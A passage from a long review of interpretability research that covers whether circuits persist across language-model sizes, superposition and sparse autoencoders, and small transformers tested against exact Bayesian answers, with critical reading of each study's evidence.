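Tigges and colleagues studied whether an algorithm persists in Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. Its developers trained every size on the same text and saved 154 versions of each network during training. Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in networks of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks, including completing the sentence about John and Mary, choosing a pronoun and making a verb agree with its subject.

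The researchers most closely examined the algorithm for the John and Mary task, which has three steps in the 160-million-parameter network. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. A second group uses this to steer later heads away from "John". The last group copies the remaining name into the prediction and lowers the score of the repeated one. For each step, the researchers measured what share of the effect came from the expected heads. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last group, both in the larger networks and throughout training once the circuit had formed.

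The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter network, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads began copying names instead, and the network's performance hardly changed. Larger networks also tended to have circuits with more parts. The correlation between network size and circuit size was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task.

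The algorithm itself differed somewhat between networks. The 160-million-parameter network did not use one type of head that the larger ones used to detect the repeated name. Heads that lower the score of repeated words helped Pythia with this task but hurt performance in GPT-2 small, the 117-million-parameter network in which researchers first worked out the circuit.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist through an 18-fold increase in size, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But it comes from one family of networks and from tasks that the small networks already do about as well as the large ones, so a different algorithm would offer little improvement. Tigges and colleagues thought that harder tasks, with more possible solutions, might well show different trends. Answering multiple-choice questions is such a task, at least for the Chinchilla family, but the smaller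 networks in that family had no version of Chinchilla's circuit to compare.

### The parts that carry the algorithm

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that a network's type of attention predicted how widely its circuits spread better than its size did. Researchers have usually expected circuits to spread over more parts as networks grow, which would make them harder to study. In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, each head computes its own keys (which determine how much weight a position gets) and values (the information it passes on). In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 networks use grouped-query attention, as do many frontier models.

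Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of a network's performance.

| Network | Attention | Names (John and Mary) | Repeated sequences | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | No working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
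| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Every Qwen network broke sooner than every Pythia network on all the tasks, even when the Qwen network was much larger. (For factual recall in the smallest Qwen network, Venkatesh's table gives one head but the text gives eight.) Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and methods. Isolating the effect of attention would require training networks that differ only in attention.

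How researchers count heads also affects the comparison. In these Qwen networks, six or seven heads share each set of keys and values, so disabling one set can disrupt all the heads that use it. Six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could affect up to 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The gap in factual recall is too large for this sharing to explain. Network size matters more when the count is expressed as a share of all heads. For factual recall in Pythia, the share falls from 94% in the smallest network, which has 144 heads, to 13% and then 9% in the larger ones.

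A circuit that breaks easily may not be easy to understand. In the two larger Qwen networks, the critical part was in the first layer for both names and factual recall. It may do something that almost every task needs, so disabling it would show little about how the network recalls a fact. In the smallest Qwen network, the most important head for names was in the 24th and last layer, and the one for factual recall was in the fifth. Anyone using those locations to find the circuits in the larger networks would have looked in the wrong layers.

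Shao and colleagues tried to predict where a circuit's parts would be in a larger network. They scored the importance of each part in a small network, then trained a mapping from these scores to scores for the parts of the larger one. They rated the resulting circuit by its average faithfulness as they kept more of the top-ranked parts. When they mapped from a 1-billion-parameter to a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 network, the circuit for multiple-choice questions scored 0.48, slightly better than the 0.47 from a direct search of the larger network. When they mapped from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, it scored 0.51, while a direct search scored 1.02.

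Shao and colleagues described the second result as a recovery of 50%, but a random mapping already scored 0.25. Recovery was 34% when counting only the improvement over random, and between 6% and 14% in three pairs of Qwen2.5 networks. The success at 3 billion parameters is also less impressive than it looks, because the direct search did unusually badly there. The mapping had to be trained on the larger network, so the prediction did not come from the small one alone. A simpler rule that matched parts at the same relative depth did no better than chance.

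Even networks of similar size can differ in their circuits. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that two models of computer code had circuits for the same concepts but processed those concepts at different depths. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that networks of about 1 billion parameters with different designs used different circuits for tasks that combine several steps. If the same is true of frontier models, researchers will have to analyse each company's models separately.

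### How the choice of comparison changes the answer

A claim that two networks share a circuit assumes that each network has one definite circuit to compare. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits in the same network using different versions of the same task. On average, two such circuits shared about 46% to 80% of their most important connections, depending on the task, the network and how the versions differed. In one of the worst cases, a circuit found on one version of a task had a faithfulness of 39% on another version, compared with 93% for the circuit found on that other version.

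Circuit searches may give less consistent results on larger networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from Pythia networks under five conditions. The share of connections common to all five fell from 71% at 70 million parameters to 14% at 1.4 billion. Yet connections found under only one condition usually worked under another as well. Larger networks probably have several routes for the same computation, with the search finding a different one each time. If so, low overlap between a small network's circuit and a large one's is weak evidence that the algorithm has changed.

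High overlap between circuits can also mislead. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one of the same design in which 75% of the weights were held at zero. For each network, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.666, which means the two networks shared about eight of their top ten heads.

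However, many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken ties in numerical order, so it tended to choose the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the networks or the extracted circuits, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. In another test, they compared groups of connections. Two extractions from one network overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

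Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties and how much overlap to expect by chance. Their experiment did not compare small networks with large ones, but the same precautions apply to such comparisons. For example, *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.67 to 0.82 between circuits in Llama networks of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. It pairs up parts whose activity is correlated, then counts the connections they share, so the figures depend on how well the pairing works and how much overlap it would produce by chance.

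## Superposition: from a toy network to production language models

Circuit research treats attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts of a network. Treating single neurons as the parts often fails, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", and a layer's dimensions are the separate numbers it uses to represent the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in a toy network small enough to draw, and other researchers then used the idea to build tools for large language models. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) presents this progression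 from theory to toy experiment to practical tool as one the field should repeat.

### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network receives a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and its transpose Wᵀ expands them again:

h = Wx

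x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features. With five features and two dimensions, the network has only 15 adjustable numbers.

The network stores a feature along an arrow in the plane, given by a column of W. A plane has room for only two arrows at right angles. When features were often active, the network of Elhage and colleagues stored only the two most important of its five features. When all five were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, it stored all of them, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

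Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap. Suppose that the arrows have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Then WᵀWx is

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

instead of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). ReLU removes the two negative numbers. A negative bias can remove the two false positives, and longer arrows make up for what the bias takes from the true value. Arrows about 1.2 long and a bias of about −0.45 restore the list exactly. Trained networks also settled on negative biases and longer arrows, although no single bias is right for features that can take any value between 0 and 1.

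This repair fails when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, their arrows partly cancel, and the network outputs zero for both. It also outputs 0.45 for feature 2, whose arrow lies between theirs, even though feature 2 is absent. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active in only 2.3% of inputs, so these errors are rare. Without the ReLU, nothing would remove the interference that even a single active feature causes, and the network would never gain from storing more features than it has dimensions.

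### Why the switch is abrupt

A simplified version shows how the best arrangement changes as features become rarer. All features are equally important, and each is 1 (active) with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could keep two features and always output the average, p, for the other three. The expected squared error is then 3p(1 − p).

The network could also store four features as two pairs of opposite arrows and drop the fifth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through one such pair. ReLU separates the two features perfectly unless both are active, which happens with probability p². The arrows then cancel, and the network gets both features wrong, for an error of 2. Two pairs and one dropped feature give a total error of 4p² + p(1 − p). The pentagon's error is a longer sum over all combinations of active features.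 The table compares the three arrangements.

| How often each feature is active | Two features kept | Two opposite pairs | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.058 | 0.030 |

The error from dropping a feature shrinks roughly in proportion to p, while the error from overlap shrinks with p², because it occurs only when two features are active together. Overlap therefore produces less error once features are rare enough. In this version, the opposite pairs become the best choice when p falls below 33%, and the pentagon when p falls below about 13%.

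At each of these points, two error curves cross. The lowest achievable error is continuous there, but its slope jumps, and the best arrangement switches abruptly from one shape to another. Elhage and colleagues derived this exactly for two features in one dimension and saw the same sharp boundary in trained networks. They also took five features arranged in a pentagon and made one steadily rarer than the rest. The pentagon stretched at first, then collapsed into two pairs of opposite features, and the network dropped the rare one.

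This is a regime change, and tests on one side of it would mislead as the Göttingen sphere tests did. A researcher who trained networks only on common features would conclude that a network can store one feature per dimension. The size of the toy network mattered much less. With many more features than dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored.

Many features of language are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues give themselves as an example. Language models have learned about several of them, though their names probably make up less than one in a million tokens. If the toy network is a good guide, a language model should therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to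 several. They were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes, which they suspected were partly an artifact of the toy network.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a language model stores features as overlapping directions, researchers need a way to recover those directions without knowing the features. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. It turns a layer's activity x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

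x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where c is a constant. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time.

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic recovered recognisable features this way from a language model with a single layer. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, training autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructed activity accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original.

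Many of the features were recognisable. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Forcing selected features to be active changed the model's output in the expected way. But these were chosen examples, and many features in the larger autoencoders were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was 2% in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so a 32-fold increase in size produced only about 11 times as many working features.

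The autoencoder method that worked on a one-layer model clearly also worked on a commercial one. The results are weaker evidence for the theory behind the method, because an autoencoder with millions of features can reconstruct almost any data. To learn whether its features are the ones the language model uses, researchers had to examine the autoencoders themselves.

### Features that split, absorb one another or change between runs

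A larger autoencoder often replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, and compare this to viewing the same data at a finer resolution. However, Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data had exactly two true features, so splitting could not reflect any finer structure. A dictionary (a set of feature directions) with 1,000 randomly constructed entries still scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two. An autoencoder can therefore split a feature merely because its objective rewards splitting.

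The objective can also favor an error called absorption. Suppose a language model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". An accurate autoencoder would activate both on "short", for a penalty of 2. An autoencoder could rebuild the activity just as well by leaving the S feature off and adding the S direction to the "short" feature. If the two original directions are at right angles, the combined direction has a length of about 1.4, and the penalty falls to that amount. The S feature then looks like a reliable detector of words that begin with S but misses some of them.

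Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. The S feature did not activate on "short", and removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Across many autoencoders, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with the autoencoder's size. The rates depend on hand-set thresholds and on this one spelling task. Making autoencoders smaller does not solve the problem, because small ones tend to merge features that often occur together.

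Absorption and splitting are faults of the tool and are not evidence against superposition. As the calculation for "short" shows, absorption can happen even when the two directions do not overlap.

Training the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points gives another check. In one pair with 3,072 features each, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the first autoencoder's features had a close match in the second. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that the features that recur across runs carried most of the useful signal, while the unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same directions in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have found the same information and divided it up differently. A description of one unstable feature may therefore apply only to one training run.

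A convincing description of a feature is not enough either. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an autoencoder at their random starting values, or barely let its directions move, and trained the rest. On a standard test of how well a written description predicts a feature's activity, these versions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did about as well on a test of editing facts. Shi and colleagues point out that the unfrozen parts still learned something, and that other tests do distinguish these versions from fully trained autoencoders. An autoencoder with frozen directions did markedly worse when researchers tried to control the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary. The results from the frozen versions are therefore better evidence against the popular scores than against sparse autoencoders.

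### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers can use practical tasks to test methods without knowing the true features. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods for steering two Gemma models towards each of 500 concepts. The score, from 0 to 2, combined fluency, instruction-following and presence of the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. A small amount of extra training scored 0.543, and adding the average difference in activations between texts with and without the concept scored 0.239. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.165 and also did worse than simple methods at detecting the concepts.

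Kantamneni and colleagues tested four settings where autoencoders might still help: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. In all four, classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse on average than logistic regression (a standard statistical method) on the raw activity, although they did better on some individual datasets.

Defenders of autoencoders have responded to the steering result by improving feature selection. Wu and colleagues had chosen each feature by its automatically written label. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features using labelled examples instead, steering scored close to the benchmark's figure for extra training but still below prompting. The original score therefore reflected the quality of the feature labels as well as the autoencoder. However, the new method requires labelled examples, and the main attraction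 of an autoencoder is that it can be trained without them.

A stronger defence of autoencoders is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. Comparisons on a fixed list of concepts cannot measure this. Marks and colleagues showed how it can be useful. They trained a classifier to tell two professions apart on data in which gender revealed the profession. A person then read descriptions of the 67 autoencoder features that mattered most in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random features left it at 24%. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 18% to 50%. The person also knew which task the classifier was meant to perform, and nobody compared the result with simply removing a direction fitted to gender.

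Larger autoencoders may not close the remaining gap. For one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 / N^0.317

where N is the number of features in the autoencoder. The formula gives 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million, and no size would bring it below 18.6%. Like the floors in other scaling laws, that limit is an extrapolation. It may come from activity that does not consist of rare features at all.

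### A prediction about the loss of large models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy network to predict how quickly the loss should fall as a network gets wider (as its dimension m grows), a number they could also measure in real language models. Their toy network had up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and they controlled the amount of superposition by changing how training shrank or stretched the arrows.

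With little superposition, the network stores about m of the most common features and drops the rest. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, that total is

Σ 1/i^α (for i > m) ∝ 1/m^(α−1)

The exponent depends entirely on the data. With α = 1.2, for example, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

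With strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from overlaps. An arrow of length 1 in m dimensions has m components whose squares add up to 1, so the average squared component is 1/m. Two arrows in unrelated directions therefore have a squared overlap of about 1/m, and since the loss depends on squared overlaps,

L ∝ 1/m

Doubling the width now halves the loss. In the toy network, this held for feature frequencies that followed quite different curves, but it failed when the frequencies fell very steeply (α above about 1.5), because large overlaps among the rare features then dominated the loss.

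Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and a typical model has at most a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' directions must overlap. In the final layer, which scores the possible next tokens, the average squared overlap did fall roughly as 1/m. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^k and found k = 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred a value of 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published scaling law for Chinchilla.

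Both values are close to the predicted 1, though each is at least two margins of error below it. This is a much more demanding test than finding recognisable features, because the toy network gave a specific number that measurements of the language models could have contradicted. Agreement on one exponent is still limited evidence about the cause. The fit also includes a constant that can vary with the model family and the test text. Another toy model gives a 1/m law for a different reason, because noise is averaged over many parameters that do the same job. Liu and colleagues think this alternative applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need.

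Depth also complicates the comparison. Wider language models usually have more layers, and the toy has no layers to process a sentence. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss from processing should fall at a similar rate as long as developers balance width and depth. Above 70 billion parameters, developers have mostly added depth, so Liu and colleagues expect a different part of the loss to become the limit there. Shi and colleagues add that the measurements cover only the final layer. They suggest testing whether overlap predicts how the loss responds when researchers change the width or the frequencies of features.

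### What the toy network assumed

Elhage and colleagues knew all the features in their toy network because they had invented them. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, and researchers can check their tools only where they know the answer. In one artificial dataset with 16,384 known features, a dictionary that contained 4,096 of the true directions and gave their exact strengths scored lower on one measure from a standard benchmark than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. Networks that play chess or Othello also allow such checks, since the state of the board is known. There, larger autoencoders recovered more of the board, but researchers could not tell them from smaller ones by the usual scores.

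The basic toy model also made the features independent. Elhage and colleagues relaxed this assumption and found that the network put features that occur together at right angles if it had room, and side by side if it had less. If space was tighter still, it merged them into one. Features of real text do occur together, so the assumption is false for language models. Researchers have not established how much this changes the way a large model arranges its features. When an autoencoder merges two related features, for example, it may have made a mistake or copied a merger that the language model made first.

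Researchers have tested linear storage, in which each feature has one direction and a strength, more thoroughly in language models. Successful steering supports it for many individual concepts. But Engels and colleagues found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles, each of which takes two dimensions. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the activity in the circle's plane had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activity. Prieto and colleagues suggest another explanation, in which a network produces the same circle by compressing twelve related one-dimensional features. Either way, an autoencoder that looks for single directions may describe the circle as many separate features.

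The evidence only partly supports the assumption that features are rare. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, well within the range where their toy model gives a 1/m law. More abstract features are harder to count than tokens, though. Engels and colleagues suggest that some of the activity autoencoders fail to reconstruct is dense, meaning it is present on most inputs.

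The basic toy model only stores features and reads them back, whereas a language model has to compute new ones. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to 100 features separately, and it did better than a network that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. They took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of the features in the task, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Networks trained with a different measure of error did learn to share neurons among all 100 features, so the result depended on the training objective.

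Elhage and colleagues also predicted that networks divided into experts, with only a few processing each token, would show less superposition than ordinary networks. Ling-1T and many other recent language models have this design, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction.

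## "Bayesian wind tunnels": small transformers tested against exact answers

Elhage and colleagues could check their toy network because they had invented its features. The same advantage lets researchers check a network's predictions, if they invent a task whose correct probabilities they can calculate. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained transformers with 2 to 3 million parameters on such tasks and called the tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". (The Ling team's wind tunnel, which compares designs for a large language model, has no exact answers and is unrelated.)

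A Bayesian reasoner gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. Language models often seem to do something similar when they learn from examples in a prompt. This is hard to verify because nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for ordinary text.

### Learning a secret code

In the simplest task, a random code pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network sees some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input.

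A version with four letters and four numbers shows what the ideal answer looks like. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible codes, all equally likely at first. If A turns out to mean 3, six codes remain, and B is equally likely to mean 1, 2 or 4. The uncertainty of a prediction is its entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

which equals log₂ n bits when n answers are equally likely.

| Pairs revealed | Codes left | Candidates for the next letter | Ideal uncertainty (bits) |
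|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With 20 symbols, the ideal uncertainty after k pairs is log₂(20 − k). It starts at 4.32 bits and reaches 1 bit after 18 pairs. (Agarwal and colleagues write that each pair removes one bit, but the first removes only 0.07.)

The network cannot succeed by memorising codes, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them and training used 9.6 million, or one in 250 billion. It only needs to exclude the outputs that have already appeared and divide the probability evenly among the rest. This simple rule gives the ideal Bayesian answer here, so success on this task alone is little evidence that the network can do more complicated reasoning.

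A harder task uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between five hidden states and produces one of five symbols at each step. Each sequence has new probabilities, which the network reads at the start. It must then keep revising its estimate of the hidden state from the symbols alone.

### How close the networks came

Agarwal and colleagues measured the average difference between the network's uncertainty and the ideal. On sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training, it was 0.003 bits for the codes and 0.000075 bits for the hidden states. At 50 steps the hidden-state error was only 0.029 bits. A variant with no attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50, so accuracy at the trained length did not guarantee a method that worked on longer sequences.

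They also compared transformers with an LSTM, a Mamba network and an MLP. The LSTM and Mamba both read a sequence in order and carry forward a fixed-size summary, but Mamba's updates depend more flexibly on the input. The MLP, a stack of ordinary layers, receives the whole sequence at once. In a third task, which tested recall, the network saw pairs of symbols and then had to supply the partner of one of them.

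| Network | Code error (bits) | Hidden-state error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | About chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with three operations: accumulating evidence, updating a belief as the hidden state changes, and retrieving a stored item by its content. In their account, transformers can do all three, Mamba has trouble with retrieval, and LSTMs can only accumulate evidence.

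The hidden-state column is weak evidence for ranking transformers against Mamba. The transformer in the table had an error of 0.049 bits, about twice Mamba's. Another transformer of nearly the same size, tuned for the task, had the error of 0.000075 bits reported above, which is about 1/300 of Mamba's. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gaps between designs.

A network can also match the ideal uncertainty without matching the ideal prediction. In the four-letter example, after two pairs, a network that split its probability between the two numbers already used would have the correct uncertainty of 1 bit but would always be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the network's full distributions with the ideal ones and found very small differences.

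### Independent tests

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) object in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that identical predictions can come from different beliefs. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 50%. So does someone who thinks the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Their predictions differ after one flip, because the second person then knows which side the coin will always show. Comparing predictions after many different sequences, as the wind tunnels do, is therefore safer than comparing them once, but the network's beliefs must still be inferred.

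Aswadi and colleagues directly estimated the beliefs of a network trained on coin flips. They had it continue a sequence many times and treated the share of heads in each long continuation as a sample of its belief about the coin's chance of heads. The samples closely followed the exact answer, both before any flips and after 32. This supports the claim that small transformers can learn Bayesian prediction, although the study used different tasks.

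The nearest thing to a replication is *Learning Source Structure* (2026), in which Feder and Urbanke trained small transformers on random sequences made from up to 64 different symbols. In these sequences, what follows one symbol can help predict what follows another. In one task, each of 16 symbols stood for a hidden pair of values that changed independently. After 1,024 symbols, the loss of an ideal predictor that knew this arrangement but not the details was 0.038 bits per symbol higher than that of one that knew everything. For a predictor that ignored the pairs, the gap was 0.124. Two-layer transformers had gaps of 0.134 and 0.143, so they had apparently not found the structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training had a gap of only 0.040. Someone who tested only the two-layer networks could have concluded that transformers do not learn this kind of structure.

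Feder and Urbanke also predicted how networks would behave outside their training conditions. They scrambled the symbols' labels in a related task and calculated that an ideal predictor, unaware of the change, would have a loss of 2.237 bits per symbol however long the sequence. The transformer's loss was 2.309. This close match is stronger evidence that the transformer uses the ideal predictor's method than a good fit to the training task, because a network with a different method could have matched the ideal in training but not on the scrambled task.

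### Patterns inside the small networks

Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mechanism and found three geometric patterns. In the first layer, the keys for different symbols, which determine how much weight each position gets, were nearly at right angles to each other, which would help keep hypotheses separate. In later layers, attention narrowed to the hypotheses that still fitted the evidence. Near the output, the values passed on by attention lay along a curve, ordered from the most confident predictions to the least.

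Between 100,000 and 150,000 training steps, the attention patterns hardly changed, but the points for confident predictions spread out along the curve and the errors late in each sequence shrank. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, attribute the geometry to ordinary training, which shifts attention towards positions that are more useful than average for the prediction.

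The evidence that the keys are at right angles is the weakest. The cosine between two keys is 0 at a right angle, and its average size was 0.052 in the code network and 0.061 in the hidden-state network. Agarwal and colleagues give 0.082 and 0.079 for random directions, but the standard estimate in d dimensions, √(2/(πd)), gives 0.058 and 0.050 at these networks' widths of 192 and 256. By that estimate, the code network's keys were slightly closer to right angles than random directions would be, and the hidden-state network's keys were further from them.

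### How well the name fits

In a Bayesian wind tunnel, researchers know the correct answer before they train the network, so the test is like calibrating an instrument with a known weight. Ordinary wind tunnels provide no such answer, and NACA's engineers learned that their drag figures were too high only by comparing tunnels with one another and with flight.

A scale model with the same shape and Reynolds number as the aircraft should have the same drag coefficient, provided that nothing else important differs. Nobody has found a comparable quantity that, if matched, would make a 2.7-million-parameter transformer and a large language model handle uncertainty alike. The two also learn from different data, which is closer to a difference in shape than in Reynolds number.

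One success proves that a transformer can learn exact Bayesian prediction, but not that a language model trained on ordinary text has learned it. Agarwal and colleagues also argue that a network that fails these tests cannot do such inference in natural language. That claim is too strong, because a small LSTM that fails under one training recipe might succeed with a better recipe or a larger size. They left open whether the geometric patterns occur in large models, and without a similarity rule, the only way to find out was to examine large models directly.

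### The same patterns in production models

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, examined openly released language models, most with between 410 million and 16 billion parameters. They measured how much of the variation in the last layer's values lay along its two main directions, for prompts on mixed subjects and for prompts on mathematics alone. They expected the values for the mathematics prompts to fall along a single line, as in the small networks. They also measured how much attention narrowed between the first layer and the last.

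| Model | Two main directions, mixed prompts | Two main directions, mathematics | Narrowing of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 73.6% | 31% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 60.6% | 63.5% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 15–20% | About 80% | 20–30% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 20.4% | 50.2% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.1% | 48.1% | 65% |
| Pythia-12B | About 19% | About 90% | Irregular |
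| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.8% | 53.3% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16 billion) | 14.1% | 39.1% | 5% |
| Small networks, own tasks | – | 88–95% | 85–90% |

The variation was more concentrated in all nine models when the prompts were only about mathematics, though only slightly so in Pythia-410M and Phi-2. Some of this would be expected however the models handle uncertainty, because mathematics prompts also share vocabulary and style. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two effects. Some figures also vary within the paper. On mixed prompts, the two directions account for 61% of the variation in Phi-2 in one place and 34% in another, and for 51% and 33% in Llama.

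A concentrated pattern matters only if it tracks uncertainty. On mixed prompts, the correlation between the main direction and the model's uncertainty had a magnitude of 0.32 in Pythia-410M, 0.34 in Phi-2 and 0.59 in Llama. On mathematics prompts, where the pattern should have been clearest, it was lower in all three, at 0.14, 0.16 and 0.51.

The keys fit the prediction less well. Their average cosines were mostly between 0.034 and 0.18, while random directions in spaces of this size would give 0.02 to 0.04. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that Pythia's keys started training at 0.35 to 0.45. Training therefore seems to have moved the keys closer to right angles, but generally not as close as random directions would be.

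The narrowing of attention varied most. Attention barely narrowed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to its compressed form of attention. Their evidence is that DeepSeek-LLM-7B, from the same company, uses ordinary attention, and its attention narrowed by 51%. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite is also divided into experts and DeepSeek-LLM-7B is not, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

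### Whether the models use the pattern

Agarwal and colleagues gave five models up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. They calculated an ideal uncertainty from the labels. Position along the main direction had a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.80 with this ideal in four models, but 0.03 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The models' own uncertainty differed from the ideal by 0.23 to 0.59 bits, which is a large error because uncertainty between two answers cannot exceed 1 bit.

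The movement along the direction disappeared when Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the labels among the words. They took this as proof that the models were responding to evidence rather than prompt length. But in their formula, the probability of a label does not depend on the word next to it, so shuffling should not change the ideal answer. The control suggests that prompt length did not cause the movement, and that the models were responding to something the formula ignores, perhaps whether the labels suited the words.

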